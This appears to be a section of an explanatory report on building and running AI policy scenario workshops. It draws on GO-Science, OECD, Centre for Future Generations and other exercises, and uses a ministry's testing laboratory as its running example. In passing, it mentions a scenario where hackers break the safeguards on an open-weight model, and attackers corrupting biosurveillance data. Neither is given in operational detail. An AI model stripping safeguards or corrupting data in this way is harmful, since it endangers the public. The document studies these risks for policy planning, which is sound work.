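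The arithmetic is right, but the ministry would have a problem even if only part of the story came true. The third step, losing access, is enough, and that could also happen through a trade dispute, a new American law or a merger. The chance of losing access by some route is therefore at least 51%, and likely higher. The 33% figure is a good reason not to bet on the whole hospital story, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk it describes.

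Scoblic and Tetlock propose leaving the scenarios without probabilities and forecasting smaller events that would point towards one scenario or another. For "Triumphant China" they suggest three questions: whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020; whether Chinese economic growth would exceed 10% in 2023; and when China's global television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. No single answer would decide much, but if forecasts across the whole cluster began moving in the same direction, Washington could reconsider its strategy before anything dramatic happened. Precise questions also make it harder for analysts to interpret all news as support for the scenario they favour.

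Their examples show how hard it is to choose the questions. Taiwan kept the island, and China's growth in 2023 was about 5%. Those answers fit "Ascendant China", "Stagnant China" and "Imploding China" equally well, and hardly count against a triumph in 2050. A useful question would have different answers under different scenarios and cover a period short enough to forecast, and there may not be many such questions.

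RAND has taken up the idea under the name Integrated Strategic Forecasting. Its analysts write scenarios, break them into drivers and observable signals, turn the most informative signals into forecasting questions, and revise the scenarios as the answers come in. *The Economist*'s "AI models are being used to predict conflict" reports on an automated version, completed in February 2026, which gave a 20% chance that Iran's regime would collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. Nobody at RAND had checked the system's inputs or outputs, which they would have done for a government client, and one forecast can't show whether the method works. *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, by RAND researchers Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), presents forecasting as an addition to scenario planning and similar techniques, not a replacement for them.

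### Forecasting from a story

In 2024 the forecaster Eli Lifland and the researcher Charlie Griffin combined scenarios and forecasts more directly at a workshop on advanced AI. Each participant wrote a scenario in five stages, from the present to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The scenarios were meant as forecasts, so participants wrote what they expected to happen.

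They then met in groups of three to read, question and revise one another's work. The organisers asked each reader to suppose they had watched the writer's scenario come true up to stage two or three, and to give the date by which they would now think superintelligence more likely than not. They asked similar questions about the chance that humanity would lose control of its future and the chance that things would go well. If a reader's date hardly changes after three stages of supposedly momentous events, then either the events aren't momentous or the reader has a different theory of what drives AI progress, and the reader and the writer can find out which. These questions also avoid the 33% problem, because the reader takes the earlier steps as given and estimates only what follows.

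Nearly all of the 23 people who completed the feedback form called the workshop a good use of their time, and they generally rated the writing above the discussion. This is weak evidence of its value, since people who choose to spend a day writing about superintelligence tend to enjoy it. Lifland himself thought the workshop was mostly valuable for making people do something they had already meant to do.

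Romeo Dean and a colleague later ran a version for a student AI safety group, with two hours of reading and discussion, then four hours alternating between silent writing and talking. They didn't have participants estimate the probability of one another's scenarios, and thought this improved the session. They added forecasts for seven AI benchmarks, which was too many for the time, and afterwards said they would have used about three. Lifland and Dean later co-wrote *AI 2027*.

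## Building a set of scenarios from uncertain factors

Each participant in Lifland and Dean's workshops wrote a single story. The ministry needs several, and its team should be able to explain why it chose them. Planners usually list the drivers, rank them by importance and uncertainty, choose a way to combine the top-ranked ones, remove combinations that contradict themselves, and write a story for each combination that remains.

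### Listing and ranking the drivers

It helps to begin with a long list of uncertain factors, because dropping one takes a minute and discovering a missing one can take months. In 2023, the British Government Office for Science (GO-Science) began the exercise behind its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) with 27 factors from desk research and expert workshops. The Centre for Future Generations started its project with 25.

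The planner's own policy should stay off the list of drivers. If the ministry counted "the state has a good testing laboratory" as a driver, half of its scenarios would already include the policy it is trying to decide on. GO-Science left all new British government action out of its scenarios so that officials could add a policy and see what it changed. Katzke points out in his Convergence Analysis essay that one actor may be able to change what another has to take as given. American controls on chip exports, for example, are a driver for the ministry but a policy choice for Washington.

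The team then scores each driver for its importance to the decision and for its uncertainty. The ministry's scores, from 1 to 5, might look like this.

| Driver | Importance | Uncertainty | What the team does with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether leading developers let foreign testers in | 5 | 5 | Combines it with others |
| How far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind the best | 4 | 4 | Combines it with others |
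| Pace of AI progress | 4 | 4 | Combines it with others |
| Relations between the United States and China | 3 | 4 | Keeps it in reserve |
| Time needed to train a tester | 5 | 1 | Puts it into every scenario unchanged |
| Public taste for AI-generated films | 1 | 4 | Drops it |

These numbers are only for sorting the list, so it isn't worth debating at length whether something is a 3 or a 4. GO-Science treated several trends the way the ministry treats training time. For example, it was fairly confident that a few companies would stay at or near the frontier (the most capable AI at the time), so it kept that trend as background in all its scenarios.

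The list of factors then has to be reduced to a handful. GO-Science grouped its 27 factors under five headings: capability, access, safety, use and geopolitics. Grouping keeps every factor, but one heading can cover things that don't always go together. "Level and distribution of use" included both how widely people use AI and what happens to their jobs, although a country could use AI everywhere and lose few jobs. Peer reviewers commented on the headings, and GO-Science's updated set, *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), made labour displacement a sixth.

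The Centre for Future Generations kept only drivers that could change major decisions, and dropped those that were mainly causes or effects of other drivers. It excluded job losses because they depend on how much AI can do unaided, and a public backlash because it matters mostly by making a treaty or a halt to development more likely. It also gave each of the nine remaining drivers a threshold, so that people could answer yes or no to whether it had been met. A "multilateral AI safety agreement", for example, has to be binding and include at least 20 countries or regions, among them the United States, the European Union and China. Without a threshold, two people could agree that a scenario includes a treaty while one imagines an agreement enforced by inspectors and the other only a public announcement.

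### Varying one driver

The simplest set of scenarios varies a single driver. *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, by the economist Korinek (2023), varies when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, which he describes as AI that can learn and perform any intellectual task a human can. In the first of its three scenarios, business goes on as usual, and AI creates better jobs than the ones it destroys. AGI arrives after 20 years in the second scenario and after five in the third. He thought each scenario had a better than 10% chance.

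Because only one factor differs between the three scenarios, Korinek and a colleague could run them all through a standard economic model. In every scenario, wages rise at first while labour is scarce. In the two AGI scenarios, wages then collapse as AGI gets close, because machines become a plentiful substitute for workers, while total output grows rapidly. A finance ministry can use this result to see when a tax system that relies on wages would run out of money.

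*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the OECD, also varies one driver, the pace of progress. It describes AI in 2030 if progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The scenarios draw on expert interviews, a literature review and extrapolations of past trends, and the paper assigns them no probabilities. In the scenario where progress slows, AI can do well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. In the one where it continues, AI can do many professional computer tasks that take a person about a month, though it still learns poorly on the job.

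The paper scores nine abilities separately, from language to handling physical objects, because a single scale of progress could suggest that every ability improves together. It also adds two variants to each scenario, "Digital-Only AI" and "Forgetful AI", in which progress continues but some abilities lag. The drawback is that a reader who wants all the possibilities has twelve descriptions to compare.

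Korinek needed only one driver because wages in his model depend mainly on when machines can replace workers. The ministry's decision depends less on timing. If developers refuse to deal with its testers, they could be useless whether AI progress is fast or slow, and adding detail about the pace of progress would not reveal this risk.

### Crossing two drivers

The ministry could build a two-by-two matrix from developers' willingness to grant access and the gap between open-weight models and the best models. GO-Science put that gap at about three months in 2026.

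| | Open-weight models trail by a few months | Open-weight models trail by years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Developers keep granting access** | The laboratory has more models to test than staff to test them | The laboratory depends on the goodwill of a few firms and hesitates to publish anything that would annoy them |
| **Developers stop granting access** | Testers download models and run them on the ministry's own computers, a few months behind the frontier | Trained testers have nothing worth testing |

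Each cell calls for a somewhat different laboratory. In the bottom left, the ministry needs its own computers more than it needs lawyers, and in the top right it needs lawyers more than computers. An official who had thought only about access would probably have missed the bottom left, where the laboratory works without anybody's permission. The matrix leaves out the other factors on the list, including how fast AI progresses, so the writers have to assume a rate of progress in each cell, and they may well do it without noticing.

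The OECD used a matrix for a meeting on AI governance on 15 and 16 October 2024. An expert group had analysed and ranked more than 100 possible benefits, risks and tasks for policymakers, and its scenarios were a main input to the meeting (OECD, 2025). Officials, business groups and trade unions discussed the scenarios in the first part of the meeting. In the second part, the member countries considered what the scenarios meant for the OECD itself (OECD, 2024).

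The OECD set has two dimensions: safety and responsibility, and inclusion and access. An ideal scenario achieves both, a worst case achieves neither, and two "suboptimal" scenarios each achieve one at the expense of the other. The four are easy to rank because every government involved claims to want both goals. The dimensions are partly uncertainties and partly choices that those governments make together. The middle two scenarios are more useful because they require people to say which goal they would give up. The set suits a meeting about where governance should be heading, in the tradition of Gaston Berger. It would be a poor test of the ministry's laboratory, which needs to know how outside events might affect it.

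### Combining many drivers

Katzke estimates that people can reason through combinations of at most about four to six drivers by hand, depending on how many values each driver can take. To handle more drivers, a team can use morphological analysis, in which it lists the possible values of every driver, removes combinations that contradict themselves, and groups the rest into a few scenarios.

GO-Science combined this with workshops. It gave each of its five headings two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations, and admitted that the extremes were unrealistically simple. The team then compared each outcome with every other outcome and removed the combinations that seemed implausible or incoherent, which left 13. Experts voted on these and chose five, which became "Unpredictable Advanced AI", "AI Disrupts the Workforce", "AI 'Wild West'", "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" and "AI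 Disappoints". The writers then put back the detail that the extremes had left out, and the final scenarios have scores from 1 to 5 on each heading.

The number of combinations grows very quickly as factors are added. Hua and Belfield's five factors for EU competition law gave 486 combinations. Katzke describes a study by Kilian and colleagues that lists 14 drivers of the risks from advanced AI, with 47 possible values between them, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. A person who spent one minute on each scenario, working eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 126 years to look at them all.

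Checking pairs makes this manageable, because most contradictions lie between two values. Take nine yes-or-no drivers. They have 2⁹ = 512 combinations, but they form only 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 pairs of drivers, and each pair has four possible pairs of values, so the team has

36 × 4 = 144

judgements to make. A tenth driver would add 512 combinations but only 36 judgements. Every "impossible" also removes a whole block of combinations at once. If two of Kilian's drivers have three values each, then striking out one pair of their values removes a ninth of the total, or almost 1.7 million scenarios. However the 47 values fall across the 14 drivers, they form at most 1,024 pairs, which at a minute each is 17 hours of work.

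| Set | Drivers | Combinations | Pairs of values | Scenarios kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Korinek, arrival of AGI | 1 | 3 | None | 3 |
| Hobbs and colleagues, AI progress to 2030 | 1 | 4 | None | 4, with 8 variants |
| OECD, AI governance | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| GO-Science, 2023 method | 5 | 32 | 40 | 5 |
| Hua and Belfield, EU competition law | 5 | 486 | 126 | None |
| Centre for Future Generations | 9 | 512 | 144 | 5, with 10 endings |
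| Kilian and colleagues | 14 | 15,116,544 | At most 1,024 | 4 |

Checking pairs saved GO-Science no judgements, because it had more pairs than combinations, although it is easier to judge whether two things could be true together than whether a whole world could exist. Checking pairs can also miss contradictions that appear only when three values are combined. People will also call some pairs impossible that are merely unfamiliar, a mistake Kahn and Wiener warned about.

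Kilian and colleagues asked experts to forecast each driver, rather than relying only on their own sense of what fits together. They then used a computer program to find the four scenarios that best captured the clusters in the answers. They called these scenarios "balancing act", "accelerating change", "shadow intelligent networks" and "emergence". Katzke objects that such scenarios are only as informative about the future as the experts' forecasts. That is a serious limitation, because experts have forecast AI badly, but the four scenarios may still be a good summary of what the field believed at the time.

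### The Centre for Future Generations project

The Centre for Future Generations has published more of its working than most groups, so an outsider can follow how it reduced 512 combinations to ten stories. The project ran from August 2024 to April 2025, which is longer than most organisers have. The centre began inviting experts in July and August 2024, sent them a first draft in September and held structured feedback sessions in November. Experts who had missed those sessions commented in writing or by telephone between January and April. The scenarios were published in *Advanced AI* in July 2025 (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025).

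The nine drivers were whether:

- AI agents can reliably do common office tasks of more than five steps;
- AI can speed up AI research at least threefold;
- safeguards prevent large-scale misuse;
- anyone knows how to align very capable AI, which means making it share its developer's goals;
- the American lead over China is narrow;
- one developer is at least a year ahead of all others;
- a very large open-weight model is available;
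- the United States and China are in an escalating AI race;
- a binding international agreement restricts the most powerful models.

Reasoning from pairs and triplets, the centre printed four rules.

| Combination | The centre's reason | Type of judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI research is not automated, and nobody can align very capable AI | Less capable AI carries less risk of misalignment, so the question matters less | Relevance |
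| One developer is far ahead, the American lead is narrow, and there is no agreement | These can't hold together while companies lead the field | Consistency |
| Powerful open-weight models exist, and nobody misuses them on a large scale | Futures with misuse are more relevant to policy | Relevance |
| The United States and China race, but AI research is not automated | Governments would not escalate without explosive gains | Plausibility |

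Only one rule deals with a contradiction. Two of them remove futures that the centre thought possible but less useful.

If we read all four rules as exclusions, we can count the combinations that remain. No rule links drivers in different groups below, so we multiply the number of combinations in each group to get the total.

- If AI research is automated, alignment and the race can each go either way, which gives four combinations. If it isn't, only one survives, with alignment solved and no race. That makes 5 out of 8.
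- The front-runner, the narrow lead and the agreement have 8 combinations, and the rules remove 1, which leaves 7.
- Open-weight models and misuse have 4 combinations, and the rules remove 1, which leaves 3.
- No rule mentions office agents, which leaves 2.

5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

The published rules removed 302 combinations, and the centre used its judgement to cut the remaining 210 to about ten. It says it had no fixed number in mind, but it wanted no more than ten to avoid overwhelming readers. The team started with futures it thought any set must include. For one, an escalating conflict between the United States and China, it assumed automated AI research, a narrow American lead and no agreement. Twelve of the 210 combinations fit. The team then asked whether changing another driver, such as alignment, would change what policymakers had to decide, and merged the variants if it would not.

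This is a reasonable way to work, but the ten scenarios depend on the team's judgement as well as on morphological analysis. A different team could have kept a different ten from the same 210 combinations. To judge the set, we would want to see the merged variants and the reasons for merging them, but the centre gives only an example.

One of the centre's rules for excluding futures also appears to contradict its explanation. The centre writes that it left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. The pairing printed beside this explanation is "open-weight models = 1, guardrails against misuse = 0", which seems to describe futures where misuse does happen. The text is probably right and the pairing wrong, because in the finished story "Decentralised mayhem", a research collective breaks the safeguards on an open-weight model, and hackers use the uncensored versions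 for a wave of attacks. The count of 210 is the same either way, but different futures remain in the set. A ministry that used the set to decide whether to restrict open-weight models would see powerful ones mainly as a source of harm, because the centre had decided in advance to look at the harmful cases.

A second slip is that the table of drivers defines a narrow American lead as less than a year, while the explanation of the rule describes it as at least a year. The rule makes sense only with the table's definition, because if an American company is a year ahead of everyone, the American lead over China can't be under a year. With an agreement, the lead could be that narrow, presumably because an international consortium might be the front-runner while American and Chinese companies compete closely behind it.

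The rule about the race is the most open to challenge, because governments can race towards a technology based on what they expect from it. The United States spent heavily on the atomic bomb before anyone knew that one would work. The centre's threshold for a race is only that both governments have launched big projects to beat each other, for instance with more than $10 billion of investment. That could happen several years before AI research speeds up threefold, or even if it never does.

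### What the panel changed

The centre invited 20 experts from universities, civil society and government to comment on its drafts. It excluded people with direct ties to industry to keep the panel independent of commercial interests. The panel therefore had no current insider who could say when a company would stop releasing its best model, although it included Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. The appendix lists 18 names, including three of the centre's own senior fellows.

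The list also shows how small this field is. It includes Kokotajlo and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Hobbs and Docherty, who later drafted the OECD paper on AI progress. If the ministry finds that all three sets agree, it shouldn't count that as three independent opinions.

The panel did improve the set of scenarios. The centre had assumed that a state-backed race between the United States and China would end in open conflict. Some experts thought a long standoff between several cautious powers was just as plausible, so the Arms Race scenario now has two endings, "Hot War" and "Multipolar World". The two endings call for quite different policies, and the centre couldn't have separated them using the drivers alone.

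Events made parts of the work out of date as it went on. The American presidential election was one of the original 25 drivers, and voters settled it in November 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model that it had trained cheaply, and the centre revised the ending of its Take-off scenario to include more developers in more countries. Changes made after the November sessions, including this one, did not go through structured outside feedback, which the centre lists as a limitation. It also acknowledges that it left out day-to-day disruption and effects on particular industries, that its panel may have missed some perspectives, and that some experts who had agreed to help did not have time for the whole process. It doesn't present the method as one that others could simply repeat.

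The writers developed the scenarios year by year. Scenarios with the same early years share the same text until an event separates them, which makes the branching points easy to find. Where a scenario has no powerful open-weight models, the writers explain why, so that readers don't think they were overlooked. An invasion of Taiwan, one of the "upstream" drivers the centre had dropped, still appears as the event that halts AI progress in "Hot War". The centre considered adding probabilities but decided against it.

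*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios (Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off), each with two endings. The centre sorts them by whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one dominant actor or many competitors control it. It worked with nine drivers for months before using just these two to explain the result. Starting with these two might have saved time, but the centre would have had no good way of knowing that they were the right ones.

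### Signs of a weak set

When two drivers tend to move together, two corners of a two-by-two matrix will be hard to write or seem silly. A quick check is to ask each participant for a newspaper headline from each corner. If the same two corners stay blank, the team needs a different driver. In a larger set, the scores for such drivers change together from one scenario to the next. The scores below are GO-Science's for its 2023 scenarios, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), with the least capable AI on the left.

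| Driver | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

Cooperation never rises above 3, and it reaches 3 only when AI disappoints. A department using this set could not test a policy in a world with both powerful AI and governments that work together. GO-Science expects more capable AI to make countries more competitive, which would explain the pattern. If that is right, cooperation is largely a consequence of capability, and there is little reason to give it its own column. The 2026 set breaks the pattern with a new scenario, "Augmented Growth", in which AI can do most of the tasks of a remote worker and allied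 countries agree on safety standards. GO-Science also warns that its new scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be used more, which may not hold if access is restricted or there are legal barriers.

The lowest point on a scale needs the same scrutiny. In February 2026, using evidence up to October 2025, Hobbs and colleagues still considered it plausible that AI in 2030 would be about as capable as it was when they wrote. Four months later, GO-Science defined even its lowest capability score as systems substantially better than those available at the time. None of its five scenarios is a true plateau, so a department worried about having spent too much on AI would need to use the OECD's plateau scenario.

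A scenario that everyone would obviously choose is also a problem, because participants relax when they reach it. In 2023 GO-Science deliberately wrote no largely benign scenario, because most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action, and the scenarios contained none. Three years later it added a happier scenario, "Augmented Growth", for balance, but governments in it still struggle to confirm that other countries are keeping to the standards. If a team can't name a hard decision that somebody faces in its good scenario, it should rewrite the scenario or cut it.

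Readers can also mistake one of the scenarios for a forecast. Korinek labelled AGI in 20 years his "baseline", with business as usual on one side and an "aggressive" five years on the other. He gave all three a real chance, but a busy reader will take the baseline as the prediction and the others as the margin of error. *Labor Market Challenges in the Age of AI* (2024), his slides for a talk at the Joint Vienna Institute ten months later, lists the 20-year scenario without that label and shortens the fast one to three to five years. Readers can make the same mistake when there is an odd number of scenarios, or when one has a name like "Progress Continues", which suggests what will happen if nothing unusual does.

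Organisers can test for an implicit scenario before the workshop by sending participants the unnamed scenarios in random order and asking which one their own department is already planning for. If nearly everyone picks the same one, it is the implicit scenario, and it can stay in the set as long as the organisers tell participants what it is.

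## Finding the time to prepare and run a workshop

Participants each need about fifteen minutes to read a set of unnamed scenarios and say which one they already plan for. Writing the scenarios takes far longer, and took the Centre for Future Generations about nine months. Most organisers need months to produce good scenarios, but the people who know most about AI can spare only hours, and AI changes while the work goes on.

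### What fits into a day

Suppose 16 people give the ministry one seven-hour day. The organiser wants them to choose the drivers, write four scenarios and test the plan for the laboratory.

| Item | Minutes |
| --- | --- |
| Whole day | 420 |
| Lunch | −60 |
| Briefing | −45 |
| Reports to the full group | −45 |
| **Left for group work** | **270** |
| Choosing drivers | −60 |
| Testing the plan | −90 |
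| **Left for writing scenarios** | **120** |

That leaves 30 minutes for each of the four scenarios, or 25 if the group takes two ten-minute coffee breaks, which the schedule doesn't include. With 30 minutes, each person can speak for seven and a half minutes per scenario in a group of four, and for less than four minutes in a group of eight. A scenario with five steps, like the hospital story, would get five or six minutes per step. People this rushed will probably write down the futures they already had in mind.

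Official guidance doesn't allow more time. GO-Science's worksheet allows three hours and 20 minutes for building a two-by-two matrix, after an earlier workshop has ranked the drivers. Participants spend 45 minutes turning at least ten uncertainties into axes and voting for two. Groups then spend 15 minutes on each future, rotating so that they build on one another's notes, and half an hour naming the results. This total is based on the shorter of the suggested times. The longer ones bring it to three and three-quarter hours, and working online adds 20 minutes. Testing a policy is an optional next step, and staff turn the notes into narratives after the workshop.

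Participants sort the axes into two categories, such as technological and social, and vote for one from each. This is worth copying because it makes the two chosen drivers less likely to move together.

### A workshop that ran out of time

Miles Brundage organised a scenario workshop on AI in Oxford in June 2017, while working at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. In his doctoral dissertation, *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he explains that he chose the method because opinions about AI's future differed so widely. He hoped that scenarios would bring out unstated assumptions, give people a common vocabulary and produce stories that outsiders could follow. Earlier writers on AI had seldom explained how they arrived at their scenarios, and few had written them for a particular decision.

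His own workshop had only a loose purpose, to inform future research by the participants and their institutions. The eleven participants ranged in age from under 20 to over 60. Most were white, male and already involved in discussions about AI, and he had chosen them partly because they were nearby. He and Lauren Keeler, a more experienced practitioner, opened with a talk on the method. One participant then showed a slide of possible drivers, and the group discussed them at length using sticky notes and whiteboards, looking for ones that were important, uncertain and possible to influence.

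The last criterion suits researchers looking for something to work on better than it would suit the ministry.

The group chose two axes, one running from cooperation to competition and the other from AI as a matter of national security to AI as an ordinary technology. Small groups then sketched scenarios for the four combinations.

| | Governments treat AI as a security matter | Governments mostly don't |
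| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperation** | "Collective Security" or "AI Arms Control": malicious software and the threat of an attack by a small group bring governments together, and universities lose influence | "Nice Happy-Clappy World": companies compete on products but share research, and taxes on AI agents spread the wealth |
| **Competition** | No name: states nationalise AI work, control exports and treat any basement project as a threat | "The Market for AI": everything is sold as a service, and investors remain important |

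Choosing the axes took so long that the groups had no time to turn their sketches into narratives or compare their scenarios, and some participants complained about this afterwards. A clearer purpose would probably have helped, since it is hard to cut short a debate about which drivers matter when nobody has said what the scenarios are for.

The workshop still helped the group separate competition from security, which Brundage thought earlier discussions of AI governance had sometimes confused. Countries can cooperate closely on a technology they all consider dangerous. Participants raised questions that were new to some of them, such as who makes the computing hardware, and risks such as AI assistants that people can't stop using. One said the day had given them a better appreciation of China, while another doubted it had changed their preferences about AI's future.

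Brundage also surveyed participants before and after the workshop. He had expected them to become less sure of their predictions, but their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, went from 58.75 to 58.59. Only nine people answered both surveys, and he had calculated beforehand that a group that small was unlikely to show a significant effect, so we can't tell from these figures whether the workshop worked.

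As another test, Brundage searched two influential policy papers for the issues that the workshop had raised. Neither the White House's 2016 report on AI nor a 2017 paper by the law professor Ryan Calo contained the word "terrorist". This shows a gap in those papers, but the scenarios may not be what led him to it. He had co-chaired the Oxford meeting on the misuse of AI four months earlier, so the subject was already on his mind.

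All nine respondents to the survey described AI research as mostly or completely open, meaning that researchers published their results quickly. When asked how open it should be once machines could do most human work, four said mostly closed and two said completely open. An organiser who knew this in advance could save time by not discussing the present state of the field and starting with the disagreement.

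### Ways to gain time, and what they cost

The organiser can reallocate the 270 minutes of group work in several ways.

| Arrangement | Writing, minutes per scenario | Testing, minutes per scenario | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four scenarios, all in one day | 30 | About 22 | Thin scenarios |
| Staff write the scenarios; 40 minutes for reading | 0 | About 57 | Weeks or months of staff work; participants' assumptions stay hidden |
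| Two scenarios | 60 | 45 | Much of the range goes missing |
| Each group takes one scenario | 120 | 90 | Nobody knows the other three well |
| Choosing drivers on another day, or by questionnaire | 45 | About 22 | Delay, and people drop out |

Using pre-written scenarios leaves the most time for testing. In *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), GO-Science estimates that a team of 4 to 16 people can test a policy against existing scenarios in one full day or two half-days, plus preparation. It estimates that the work takes several weeks if the team has to write new scenarios first. RAND's crisis games on AI fit into two hours because the players receive a finished story.

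Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil-society groups, used this approach for a meeting in Washington in July 2026. Its paper *Planning for More Than One Future* describes months of research and consultation with a partner organisation, the Windfall Trust. The 46 participants came from AI companies, trade unions, civil society and international bodies. They received two accounts of 2030 and a starter list of policies. In "Slow", disruption is gradual, and people work fewer hours than they would like. In "Fast", jobs disappear faster than new ones appear. Over two days, small groups amended the list and voted.

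The two scenarios were different enough to change people's advice. Participants in the American discussions generally wanted more training in both futures, while those in the global discussions tended to think it mattered mostly in "Slow". But many participants felt uneasy that the policies didn't match the scale of "Fast". The starter list may be part of the reason, since people who are given a list tend to edit it. Participants also disagreed about how the advice would change if a few firms dominated AI, but the scenarios were built around pace and weren't designed to examine that.

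Organisers learn more about what participants think causes what by having them write the scenarios, because people who read a finished scenario mostly reveal whether they like it. The ministry could compromise by having staff write each story up to 2028 and letting the groups decide what happens next. Participants would start from the same facts but still have to say what they expect developers, criminals and parliament to do.

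Borrowing a set of scenarios takes even less time. A team interested in employment could start from the World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy*, which looks ahead to 2030. *Imagining Our AI Future to Inform Today's Policy Discussions* (Lee, 2025) describes two short workshops at Georgetown University that gave participants only types of future. One used societal growth, collapse, continuation and transformation over 25 years, and participants worked out how AI might contribute to each and when a policy would have to take effect. The other asked for possible, plausible, probable and preferable futures. These labels need no research, but a group in the second workshop could describe the same world three times, because a probable future is also plausible and possible. The first set reduces this risk because growth and collapse have to differ. Neither set addresses whether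 developers will give the ministry's testers access.

If the groups work in parallel, each has two hours for one future. But each group needs its own facilitator, and if the four groups share the 45 minutes for reports, each has about 11 minutes to explain its scenario to the others. Brundage later wished his groups had finished their scenarios and passed them round for discussion.

Spreading the work over several sessions lets staff write between meetings, but some experts will probably miss a session. If each of the 16 experts has an 80% chance of making any given date, and the dates are independent, about eight will attend all three sessions on average (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%). The rest will need a briefing on what they missed.

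Written rounds avoid the need to find a date when everyone can meet. In a Delphi exercise, a panel of experts answers a series of questionnaires, usually seeing a summary of the others' answers before each new round. GO-Science suggests about six weeks for a stage that combines a Delphi exercise with interviews and a search for emerging trends. The method works well for ranking drivers, but respondents who don't understand a question can't immediately ask what it means.

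A single round of written comments before a meeting may give the most benefit for the time it takes. Before the 2017 misuse workshop, Brundage and his co-chair, Shahar Avin, sent out a paper listing types of misuse and asked participants and outsiders for comments. The replies helped them sort plausible risks from implausible ones before about three dozen people met for two days.

### How much detail to give participants

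A pilot workshop on AI for detecting disease outbreaks offers the best evidence on how much to leave open when preparing one. In *Violet Teaming in Practice*, Batalis, Connors and colleagues (2026) designed it around violet teaming, which combines red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) with blue teaming (defending it) and also considers the laws, institutions and habits that surround the system. Without using any software, participants discussed an imaginary AI capability for biosurveillance, the continuous monitoring of people and the environment for dangerous organisms.

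The organisers put the experts into groups of four or five and tried to give each group a biosurveillance researcher, a technical specialist, someone who had run or advised on government programmes, and a security expert. A moderator in each group explained the scenario, answered questions and took notes. The workshop had three linked sessions, each with about an hour of group work and a short debrief.

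In the opening session, participants advised the US Department of Defense on which AI capabilities would most improve its biosurveillance. They then played well-resourced attackers deciding whether the capability they had proposed would help them cause harm. Finally, as government officials, they had to deploy the same capability while dealing with the weaknesses they had found.

The groups playing attackers found that this particular capability was not much use for designing more dangerous pathogens, the AI risk discussed in much of the public debate, and would make their plans slower and more complicated. They saw more promise in corrupting the system's data to create false alarms, which could hide a real attack or destroy trust in the system.

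In the third session, participants turned such findings into remedies. One group worried that an intruder could make the system display a false laboratory result. Better cybersecurity would reduce the risk but not remove it, so the group proposed that officials telephone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. In another case, policy experts pointed out that the agency in the scenario had no legal authority to do what participants had proposed, so the group changed its plan.

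Linking the sessions saved time because nobody had to learn a new subject after lunch. The organisers also found that announcing all three sessions at the start made people more candid about misuse, since they knew they would have a chance to fix the problems. But an uninteresting choice in the first hour would affect the next two.

The organisers had left some details of the attackers' scenario unspecified, and groups sometimes spent part of the hour debating what to focus on. But these open-ended discussions also produced the most valuable and original ideas. Batalis and colleagues conclude that open scenarios are suited to generating ideas, while detailed ones are suited to testing a particular plan and make it easier to compare groups. They were judging their own workshop and had no second version to compare it with, but they report the drawbacks of their choices as well as the benefits.

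The ministry could specify the details that participants would otherwise argue about and leave open the questions it wants the workshop to answer. The hospital scenario should state the date, the number of testers, the law in force and the developers' refusal. It should probably not state how the criminals got hold of the model, because a group that has to work that out may think of a route that the laboratory could block.

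Mixed groups also take more time because participants lack shared background knowledge. Everyone in the pilot was sometimes outside their own field, and as a result the conversation occasionally wandered or stayed abstract. The organisers recommend an introductory session or fuller reading beforehand. For the ministry, two pages would cover what a tester does, what current law allows and what "access" means. Some participants won't read them, so the 45-minute briefing should go over the essentials again.

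### Facilitators, timetables and notes

Skilled facilitators are scarce, and Brundage lists this scarcity among the reasons scenario workshops are hard to scale up. GO-Science's advice to facilitators is mostly about what to say when a discussion gets stuck. If a group's scenario drifts towards paradise, the facilitator can ask about the downsides, and if it drifts towards catastrophe, the upsides. If people can't let go of present constraints, the facilitator can ask them to describe their own lives in thirty years' time. Facilitators also have to stop a single set of values from dominating, since "cutting red tape" means efficiency to one participant and lost safeguards to another.

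Good preparation can make up for some lack of experience, as an online event for about 90 people showed. The World Economic Forum and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley asked the technology blog Techdirt for a workshop on positive futures for AI, and explained that they had already invited people for a date two weeks away. Techdirt's *How We Created A Virtual Workshop* gives the timetable, which had five exercises, each narrower than the last:

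- To warm up, groups named things that AI would make abundant and things that would become scarce as a result, much as abundant information has made attention scarce.
- They designed a "dashboard" of what society should try to improve, with measures for each item. Another group then looked for ways in which pursuing those measures could go wrong.
- They wrote four newspaper headlines: an obstacle to the good future, a hopeful development, a setback and a final success.
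- They described the institutions and movements of their world. Halfway through, the organisers announced an earthquake with millions of people hurt, and asked how those institutions would respond.
- Each person took on the role of someone living in that world and discussed with the others whether life there had meaning.

The earthquake is worth borrowing because a sudden event takes only a minute to announce and quickly shows whether a group has thought about how its world works. The ministry could announce after an hour that its six best testers have left for a private company.

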